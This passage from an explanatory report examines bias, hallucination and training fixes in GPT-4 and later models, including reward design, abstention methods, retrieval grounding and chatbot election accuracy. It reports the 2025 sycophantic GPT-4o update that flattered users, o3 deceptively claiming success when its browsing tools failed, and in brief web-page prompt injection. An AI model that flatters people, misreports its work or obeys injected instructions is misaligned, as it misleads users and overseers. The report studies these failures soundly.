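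Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse. This may be consistent with the earlier finding about open prejudice, because Hofmann and colleagues had named African Americans as a group rather than the dialect. Training may teach a model to avoid prejudice when a prompt names the group, but not when it names only the dialect.

### Passing explicit tests and failing implicit ones

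GPT-4 does well on explicit tests, which ask about stereotypes openly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues asked it questions without giving it enough information to answer, such as which of two people had not worked hard enough to keep a job. GPT-4 chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with ideas. They gave each model a list of words and told it to write one of two group labels after each. To calculate the score, they found the share of words in each of two categories that received the stereotyped label, added the two shares and subtracted 1. A score of 0 is neutral and 1 is completely stereotyped.

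In one answer, GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities subjects to "girl" and five of seven sciences to "boy". The score is therefore

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

In another answer, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1. Bai and colleagues tested eight models with more than 33,000 prompts and found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

They also asked for decisions that required comparing people. GPT-4 tended to suggest that Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings, and to recommend a White candidate for an executive job and a Black one for a secretarial job. According to *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time. In the same paper, a one-point rise in the association score was linked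 to about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision.

The race test is weakened by its use of "black" and "white", which are also colours. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Aligned but Blind*, testing Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. The model's agreement with openly racist statements fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, but its share of biased answers on the association test rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% is neutral. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, only 38.5% of the post-trained model's answers were biased.

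Measurements inside smaller Llama models suggested that post-training had made them more likely to treat the ambiguous words as colours. When the researchers inserted the internal signals for race, the share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training against racism may therefore fail to take effect when a prompt does not clearly concern race, so the colour-word results probably overstate bias against people with Black names.

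Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the association test on newer models, using 15 stereotypes. GPT-4.1 scored 0.41 on average, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13. Turning on reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18 but had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Labellers and written guidelines

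The reward model in RLHF reflects the average labeller's preferences, so it can turn a majority opinion into a general rule. Suppose seven out of ten labellers prefer an answer that calls a disputed tax fair. The reward model will tend to score that answer higher, and training will make that answer more likely for every user, including those who agree with the other three labellers.

Labellers also follow instructions. OpenAI told its contractors to reward the model for refusing certain requests and for answering appropriately on sensitive subjects such as medicine and law. It also had GPT-4 classify answers using written rubrics, with categories such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal and disallowed content. These classifications provided a further reward during training, so the people who wrote the rubrics helped decide which requests GPT-4 would refuse and in what tone.

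OpenAI's examples show how such choices convey values. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 refused and warned about smoking. A later version suggested shops but first said it could not endorse smoking. When asked for jokes for a friendly roast of a Muslim man who uses a wheelchair, the early version wrote demeaning ones. The release version declined because jokes about religion or disability might offend, and OpenAI commented that "assuming offensiveness can itself be offensive".

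Feedback can also disadvantage a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which reward models often scored African American English lower than other text and were about 4% less accurate when judging it. A model trained on such scores learns to avoid the dialect even if no guideline mentions it.

OpenAI admitted in a footnote to the system card that it had designed and tested its safety measures "primarily in English and with a US-centric point of view". Most of the post-training data was also in English. The company had not thoroughly tested the measures in other languages and expected mistakes, such as labelling text as hateful when it would not be hateful in another culture.

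### Which causes have experimental support

The clearest way to establish a cause of bias is to train models that differ in only one respect. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in the selection of text they were trained on. Removing Reddit posts from one selection brought gender bias closer to neutral on two tests, but racial bias moved in one direction on one test and in the opposite direction on the other. Training text therefore affects bias, but removing a suspect source may not reduce every kind.

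Chance also affects how biased a model is. Among ten models that differed only in their random seed, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points, while overall scores varied by about 4.

The researchers also swapped internal signals between base models and their post-trained versions. Swaps in either direction had nearly the same effect on stereotyped preferences, which suggests that post-training left the learned associations largely in place. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, so GPT-4 may behave differently.

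Experiments on GPT-4 show that names, dialect and the form of a question can change its answers. The claim that its prejudices came from web text is an inference from other models and from the content of the web. The claim that labellers influenced its left-of-centre questionnaire scores is also an inference. OpenAI is better placed to test both explanations because it has the training data and the pre-RLHF version of GPT-4.

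## Corrections made by training the model

OpenAI corrected GPT-4 mainly in post-training, by changing which answers earned a reward. Such a correction reaches every product that uses the model, which is useful but can also suppress text that would be acceptable in some of them. The *GPT-4 System Card* gives the example of "I will kill you", which is out of place in a chatbot for children but may be acceptable in a story.

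### Training against false statements

To reduce open-domain hallucinations, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual. It also gathered labelled comparisons between answers and trained its reward models on them, so that accurate answers would score higher.

Users can flag only the errors they notice. Many people would spot a wrong capital city, but few would notice that a cited journal article does not exist. The flagged answers therefore probably contain too few of the obscure errors that GPT-4 models make most often.

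For closed-domain hallucinations, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce the comparisons itself:

1. Give GPT-4 a prompt and save its response.
2. Give GPT-4 the prompt and the response, and tell it to list all the hallucinations. If it finds none, move on.
3. Give GPT-4 the prompt, the response and the list, and tell it to rewrite the response without the hallucinations.
4. Give GPT-4 the prompt and the new response, and tell it to list the hallucinations again. If it finds none, keep the original and the new response as a pair. Otherwise repeat, up to five times.

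Suppose an article reports that a factory has closed, and GPT-4's summary adds that 300 people lost their jobs. If GPT-4 lists this number as a hallucination, it writes a new summary without the number. OpenAI then adds both summaries to the reward model's training data, with the new one marked as the better answer.

This method is weak because GPT-4 checks its own output. If it misses the invented number in step 2, the summary produces no correction. If it removes one invention and misses another, the reward model learns to favour an answer that still contains an error. GPT-4 can also list a correct detail as invented, and the pair then trains the model to leave out something true. Having the source text in the prompt makes checking easier, but attestation bias could still lead GPT-4 to accept an unsupported claim.

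OpenAI used GPT-4 to evaluate answers during training and also, in part, to test the trained model for closed-domain hallucinations. An error that GPT-4 cannot detect could therefore be missed in both the training and the automatic test. OpenAI also used human evaluations, which reduces this risk.

### The gain on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether a model can tell facts from false statements that sound right, such as popular sayings and misconceptions. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. GPT-4 correctly chose "yes", although the proverb that you can't is far more common in ordinary text. The question about Elvis Perkins, which GPT-4 got wrong, comes from the same test.

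OpenAI reported that its measures against hallucination raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%. According to the technical report, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF. RLHF did not change GPT-4's exam results on average, so it probably trained the model to give true answers over familiar ones more often and added few new facts.

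After this gain, GPT-4 still got about four in ten questions wrong. OpenAI also did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, which could have inflated the score.

The test's questions target misconceptions, so it does not measure how often a model invents a reference, gets an obscure date wrong or adds details to a summary. In OpenAI's version, GPT-4 chose from a list of answers, a format that allows lucky guesses and gives no credit for "I don't know". *Self-Memory Alignment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that adversarial question sets in general provoke hallucinations effectively but concentrate on particular situations, so they are a poor guide to ordinary questions.

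### Rule-based reward models

After RLHF, GPT-4 sometimes complied with harmful requests, and sometimes refused harmless ones or hedged too much. OpenAI attributed some of this to instructions that did not tell its labellers clearly enough what to reward. It meant the further reward mentioned earlier to correct this. That reward comes from what OpenAI calls a rule-based reward model, in which GPT-4 classifies answers using written rubrics.

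The classifier receives GPT-4's answer, the rubric and, optionally, the user's prompt. It returns the letter of the category that fits the answer. One rubric that OpenAI published has categories A to R. Category A is an apology and refusal with no reasons, B is a refusal that explains which safety setting is responsible, and Q is an answer that neither refuses nor contains anything harmful.

GPT-4 then receives a reward for refusing requests known to be for harmful content and for not refusing requests known to be safe. To teach the difference, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into permitted ones that were as similar as possible and used the classifier to make sure GPT-4 did not refuse the permitted ones.

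The two reward models could conflict, for example if labellers had preferred a long, apologetic refusal but the rubric required a short one. OpenAI rewrote some of the conflicting comparisons and set the weight of the rule-based reward high enough to override unwanted preferences.

The combined measures greatly reduced openly offensive text. RealToxicityPrompts is a set of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, used to test whether a model produces toxic text. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

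These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the rule-based rewards, because the two models also differed in pretraining and in the rest of post-training. The toxicity figure also does not measure most of the biases described earlier, such as a lower score for a job applicant or a missing recommendation for a scan, because they involve no toxic language.

### Why refusals do little for bias

Refusal training can work when a user openly asks for a stereotype, for example by using a leading question to get the model to demean a group. But most biased answers follow ordinary requests, which give the model no reason to refuse. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that GPT-4 could still produce stereotyped or discriminatory content in response to such requests, and that refusals and filtering training data could not effectively fix unequal performance between groups.

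One of its examples is the question "Who are the people getting married?" An early version of GPT-4 gave several sample sentences about a couple called Lisa and Mark, and OpenAI pointed out that they assumed a wedding involves a man and a woman. The release version replied that it could not provide information about individuals and asked for names or more context.

This reply avoids the assumption, but it does not show that training removed the assumption from the model. A request for a short story about a wedding contains nothing that calls for a refusal, and the same couple could reappear in the story. In the experiments on smaller models described earlier, post-training left learned stereotypes largely in place, which makes this more likely.

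In another example, a user asked for a program to calculate attractiveness from gender and race. The early version suggested a base score of 60 for men and 70 for women, and added or subtracted points for race. The release version included a warning that the topic was subjective and potentially controversial, but still wrote a program. Anyone who copied only the code would lose the warning. OpenAI concluded that caveats may not be enough to discourage unsafe use.

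Refusals can also create disparities between groups. A model may decline to write insulting jokes about one religion but write them about another, or it may refuse harmless requests more often when they mention a particular group. The system card gives no refusal rates by group, so it does not show how common either problem is. OpenAI warned that refusals can give a false sense of assurance.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

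Preference training can also make a model less truthful, because people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI noted in the 2023 system card that such sycophancy can get worse as models grow.

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

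OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user states a false belief. An answer that corrects it scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while an answer that agrees scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the correction scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.45. If its weight falls to 40%, the agreeable answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.50, and training makes agreement more likely.

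OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to catch sycophancy, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and sycophantic answers please users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

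On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery, which users tire of, but it would do less about pleasing false answers whose errors nobody discovers.

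OpenAI also promised to treat hallucination and other behavioural faults as reasons to block a release. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, and that fully solving the problem would take larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

OpenAI published no error rates for the withdrawn version, so its effect on factual accuracy is unknown. Experiments on a smaller model show that preference training can raise or lower accuracy. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied RLHF to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 35.3% on CRAG, the set of factual questions used for training, but rose on three other sets, in one case from 49.2% to 60.8%. When the model also received retrieved documents, RLHF reduced wrong answers on all four sets.

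### Training models to abstain

TruthRL mainly tests a reward that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The usual reward gives −1 for anything but a right answer, so the model has no reason to abstain.

During training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the model writes one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the usual reward gives both −1. Both equal the average, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. The three-way reward gives the wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0, for an average of −0.5. The abstention is now above average and the wrong answer below it, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions.

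For comparison, the researchers also used R-Tuning, which trains a model to imitate the answers it is given. They had the model answer each training question 256 times. If it was never right, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" before training.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B without documents, averaged over the four question sets. The last column is the share of responses that were neither right nor wrong.

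| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The model trained with TruthRL gave 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the model rewarded only for right answers. It also gave no answer to almost half the questions, similar to what OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA.

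The model trained with R-Tuning withheld about as many answers as the one trained with TruthRL, but it was worse at choosing which to withhold. It also abstained needlessly on a test of grade-school mathematics. The original model solved 83.0% of the problems, but after R-Tuning it abstained on 91.3% of them. After TruthRL it solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

With documents supplied, TruthRL got 56.6% of the CRAG questions right and 19.4% wrong. When the researchers raised the reward for "I don't know" from 0 to 0.5, wrong answers fell by 3.6 percentage points, but right answers fell by 6.1.

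Developers can instead vary the penalty for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. By the formula given earlier for scoring tests, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident for homework help and more than 99% confident for medical diagnosis.

Rewarding a model for abstaining can also make it abstain too often. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that standard reinforcement learning sometimes produced a model that always abstained. Once a model abstains nearly every time, almost all the answers in a group earn the same reward, so training does very little to move the model back towards solving problems.

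Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

(1 − c) × log *p*(right) + c × log(1 − *p*(wrong))

where *p* is the probability of each outcome and *c*, between 0 and 1, sets the level of caution. The logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number. A model that always abstains therefore scores very badly on the first term, and training keeps pushing it to attempt answers.

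Arora and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction in the prompt, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have withheld an answer to at least 73% of the problems, most of which it would otherwise have got wrong.

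### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

Other methods are meant to make the answers themselves more accurate. In *Self-Memory Alignment*, a model answers short factual questions several times, and a separate model checks each answer against a reference answer. The researchers then train the first model to prefer its right answers to its wrong ones. Using reference answers avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's loop.

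The method works because models can often correctly answer questions that they get wrong on a single attempt. Baichuan, a Chinese model, got many more questions right in at least one of eight varied attempts than in one standard attempt. Zhang and colleagues report improvements on all seven tests, including general helpfulness, whereas earlier training on open-ended questions had damaged other abilities. However, they count "I don't know" as incorrect, so their evaluation does not measure whether a model abstains when it should.

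Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, combine accuracy training with a separate filter that withholds answers with low confidence. They compare methods at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered, since any system can make fewer errors by answering less. The number of errors left is then

errors before − net answers corrected − wrong answers withheld

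Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. If training also reduces the errors in those 70 answers by four, 12 are left, or 17%.

By this accounting, TruthRL was no better than the best filter at choosing which questions to decline. With either method, an average of about 84% of the declined questions were ones the original model would have got wrong. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers. Accuracy training followed by a filter had an average error rate 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning's but only 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, which it beat in 17 of 27 comparisons.

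The filter also lets each organisation choose its own threshold without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues found that changing TruthRL's abstention reward barely altered how often the model answered. In the original TruthRL experiments, the same kind of change moved the abstention rate between 15.4% and 33.7%, so the reward's effect on abstention seems to depend on the model and the data.

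A third comparison gives weaker support to both approaches. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to decide which answers from a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model to show. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selector showed 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A simpler confidence filter showed 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. Changes to reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain, though each run used only 504 questions.

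On a second set of questions, for which nobody had adjusted it, the selector scored worse than a system that never answers. Abstention learned on one kind of question may therefore fail on another. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier research that found the same problem with instruction training, and other work in which fine-tuning weakened a model's ability to abstain. A company that adapts a model that abstains when unsure to its own documents or style would need to test afterwards whether the model still does so.

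## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

Retrieval grounding is meant to supply facts that a model lacks, which training the model to abstain cannot do. A program searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the user's question and adds that text to the prompt, so the model does not have to answer from memory alone. Researchers usually call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and an organisation can correct or replace a document without retraining the model.

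The retrieved documents can come from a company's rulebook, a database of court opinions or the web. OpenAI turns browsing on by default in ChatGPT, though many requests through the API do not use it.

A question about abortion law shows how retrieval works and where it can fail. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked commercial legal research tools when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. The US Supreme Court had used this standard to judge state restrictions on abortion before a fetus is viable. It abandoned the standard in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which overruled *Roe v. Wade*, so the correct answer is that the standard no longer applies under the federal constitution. The original GPT-4 learned mostly from text written before *Dobbs*, so retrieval should help here.

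### Splitting and embedding the documents

According to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, in the most common setup a program divides the source texts into passages and embeds each one in a vector space. For the abortion question, these would be court opinions and articles about the law, and a passage might be a few paragraphs long.

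Splitting a document into passages can separate a statement from the text that qualifies it. A court opinion may describe a law on one page and strike it down ten pages later. When Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis tool, it stated that a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land was in force and cited an opinion that had struck the law down. The researchers could see which documents the tools retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so the model may not have received the court's conclusion, or may have received it and not used it.

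To embed a passage, a separate model turns it into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then embeds the user's question in the same way. The model has learned to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

Retrieval can select an irrelevant document because its wording resembles the question's. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. They also asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with a different judge, probably because the opinion is short, uses the word "judge" nine times and concerns a plaintiff called William Luther.

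### Ranking the passages

The program now compares the question's vector with the vector of every passage, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. To get q · d, the program multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The vectors' lengths, |q| and |d|, are each the square root of the sum of that vector's squared numbers. The formula gives 1 when both vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

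Suppose that vectors had only two numbers and the question's was (3, 4). An article from 2015 that explains the undue burden standard has the vector (4, 3), and a passage from *Dobbs* has (12, 5). The scores are

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96

(3 × 12 + 4 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 56/65 = 0.86

The outdated article ranks first. It is closer to the question because it discusses when the standard applies, and the formula has no term for a passage's date. The formula also doesn't account for which court wrote an opinion or whether a later opinion overruled it. A developer can add filters for these details, but somebody has to record them for every document and keep the records current.

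Some passage will always rank first, even if nothing in the collection answers the question. The search for the fictional judge shows what can happen as a result. A developer can set a minimum score and tell the model when no passage reaches it, but the model must then report that it found nothing. OpenAI tested its reasoning models on browsing tasks with the browsing tools disabled or returning errors. o3 responded deceptively 61% of the time, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had rewarded in training for reporting that it could not complete a task.

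### Putting passages in the prompt

The program puts the highest-ranked passages into the prompt, along with the question and usually an instruction to rely on them. If it includes only two or three, the one about *Dobbs* may be missing. Including many more adds irrelevant text, and Magesh and colleagues cite research showing that passages that only looked relevant made answers worse.

Even when the prompt contains the right passage, a model may show the attestation bias described earlier and answer from what it learned in training. Magesh and colleagues expect this especially with exceptions to a general rule, because the training text probably contains far more about the rule.

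Web pages bring another risk, called prompt injection, because a page can contain instructions aimed at the model, such as an instruction to recommend a certain product. OpenAI trains its models to ignore such instructions, as one of several defences.

### Writing the answer and its citations

Finally, the model writes an answer and cites the passages. On the undue burden question, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave the old rule as if it were still valid. It cited three articles that all discuss the reversal, including one with "the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. The search had found suitable documents, so the error arose later, in the choice of passages or in the model's reading of them.

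Other errors were misreadings. A court had described how the company that runs the online game *Second Life* announced that it would recognise players' intellectual property. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, presented the company's promise as the court's own position. In several other answers, it reported the opposite of what a court had decided.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. The three articles on abortion law exist but do not support the claim. In another trial, Lexis+ AI applied the undue burden standard and cited a real case that no court had overturned. The case described the standard but relied on a precedent that *Dobbs* had overruled, so the citation was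 inadequate for the user's purpose.

A missing citation can also be a warning. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it. They suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw's database marks as bad law. If so, the statements that most need checking appear without a source.

### Legal research tools compared with GPT-4

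LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which is true only if it means that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the main test, so that nobody could suspect them of picking ones the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to the three tools and to GPT-4 Turbo, which had no documents to consult. They scored the answers by hand. Another labeller,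 who had not seen the scores, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48.

The table gives the results for the three tools. "Incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without citations. The last three rows are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers, and one answer can have several causes.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
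| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Average length in words | 219 | 350 | 175 |
| Cause: poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Cause: source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Cause: reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI achieved this partly by answering fewer questions, and the direct answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not cases and statutes, so it often had no suitable documents to draw on.

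The causes of the errors suggest that Westlaw's tool did much worse than Lexis+ AI mostly because of how its model used the documents it retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to errors in about 8% of all Lexis+ AI's answers (47% of 17%) and 7% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to about 5% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's answers were also longer, so each had more chances to contain a false statement. Its tool appears to run on GPT-4, so the result is also evidence of how GPT-4 handled legal documents in 2024.

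The tools did best on questions with a false premise. When asked for a case in which government negligence violated the right to due process, Lexis+ AI explained that negligence cannot violate that right and cited supporting cases. GPT-4 also handled these questions well without any documents, so retrieval may have contributed little to the tools' success.

These rates do not estimate how often a lawyer would meet an error in daily work. Magesh and colleagues used only 202 questions and made them hard on purpose, to test the companies' claims. The products also change, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. The rates cannot be compared with the 58% that Dahl and colleagues found for GPT-4 without retrieval, because the questions were different. Within these limits, the study refutes the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucination from legal research.

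### Whether medical sources support the answers

A team that reads every cited source by hand can check only a limited number of answers. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) automated this checking with SourceCheckup, a system that uses GPT-4 to judge whether a source supports a statement. They ran it on five leading models and 1,200 generated medical questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4's judgements agreed with those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

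*When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises results showing that a working link did not guarantee that the source supported everything in an answer, including for models that used retrieval. An answer is fully supported only if every statement in it is. If an answer contained ten statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being supported, only about 60% of such answers would be fully supported (0.95¹⁰). A long medical answer can therefore have good sources for nearly everything and still contain one piece of advice that none of them supports.

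The 88% agreement is good enough to compare models that differ widely. It is less reliable for judging a single answer, since GPT-4 and the doctors disagreed on about one pair in eight.

### The same models with and without browsing

A comparison between a legal tool and GPT-4 mixes the effect of retrieval with every other difference between the products. OpenAI's tests for the GPT-5 system card come closer to isolating the effect of retrieval, because the company ran the same five reasoning models with browsing off and on, using the LongFact and FActScore prompts described earlier. The table shows the share of claims that were false with browsing off (OpenAI) and on (OpenAI).

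| Model | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, where it cut every model's error rate by more than 70%. Biographies need dates, jobs and places that may appear only once or twice in the training text, and a search can find them. Broad concepts appear throughout the training text, so browsing helped less with those. o4-mini's error rate on concepts rose with browsing.

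Models with access to the same web still differed in accuracy, with o3 making more than five times as many errors per claim as gpt-5-thinking. This fits the legal results, in which similar searches led to very different answers.

The comparison includes no GPT-4 model. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on these prompts only with browsing off. With browsing on, it tested GPT-4o on prompts typical of ChatGPT users, and 12.9% of the model's claims were wrong. On the same prompts, the error rate was 9.6% for gpt-5-main, GPT-4o's successor, and 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking (OpenAI). GPT-4o's answers averaged 6.8 correct claims, which implies roughly one wrong claim per answer.

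The grading may favour browsing somewhat, because the grader, o3, also used the web and could find the same page as the tested model. If that page was wrong, o3 could mark an answer that repeated the error as correct.

A model's citations are less accurate when it cannot search. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* reports that GPT-5, when tested on literature reviews without internet access, got citations wrong 39% of the time. It invented or garbled half as many citations as GPT-4o did.

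### Chatbots that search the web in 2026

The chatbots of 2026 run on newer models than GPT-4, and many of their remaining errors come from old, incomplete or false sources. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its fact checkers scored repeated answers to 22 questions for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic topics.

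Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But some answers presented an outdated figure or policy as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. A page about England can look like an excellent match for a question that does not mention Scotland, even if its rules do not apply there.

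In another analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several gave misinformation, both before and after the charity published its own articles on the claims. A correct page on the web therefore does not guarantee that a chatbot will find it or use it over other pages. The two results may differ because established topics such as voter ID have many reliable pages, while more pages may repeat a new rumour than correct it.

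Election questions are especially hard for retrieval. As States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* points out, American deadlines, polling places and candidates vary by state, county and precinct and change with every election. Pages for two different years may use nearly the same words, so comparing their text does little to separate them. A voter who gets an answer based on the wrong year or state can miss a deadline.

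In October 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reported a Washington Post test of six popular chatbots. The newspaper asked for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that was not on the ballot. Anthropic's Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. In 48% of cases, the chatbots did not give the address's congressional district.

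Many of the errors came from inaccurate websites that appeared to be AI-generated. A chatbot that accurately reports what such a page says may still mislead the voter by repeating another model's hallucination. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged for partners to supply trusted election information, but according to Schaul and Duncan this did not prevent significant errors.

Chatbots did better on simpler questions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a September 2026 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, judged 29% of answers to general questions in English incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. About 12% of all answers were inaccurate or outdated and could have seriously misled a voter. Another 16% were accurate but left out important information, such as a deadline. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate.

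Accuracy can also improve quickly. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 chatbot answers from late 2025 and early 2026. In follow-up tests covering Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, error rates for both models tested fell to zero, according to CyberScoop, a news site. Yet 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primary elections for governor were incomplete, so an answer with no false statements could still leave a voter unaware of a candidate. The chatbots also sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

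These studies used different questions and counted different faults, so their rates are not directly comparable. For example, a complete guide for one address contains dozens of facts that could be wrong, while an answer about a registration deadline contains only one.

### Why retrieval does not settle bias

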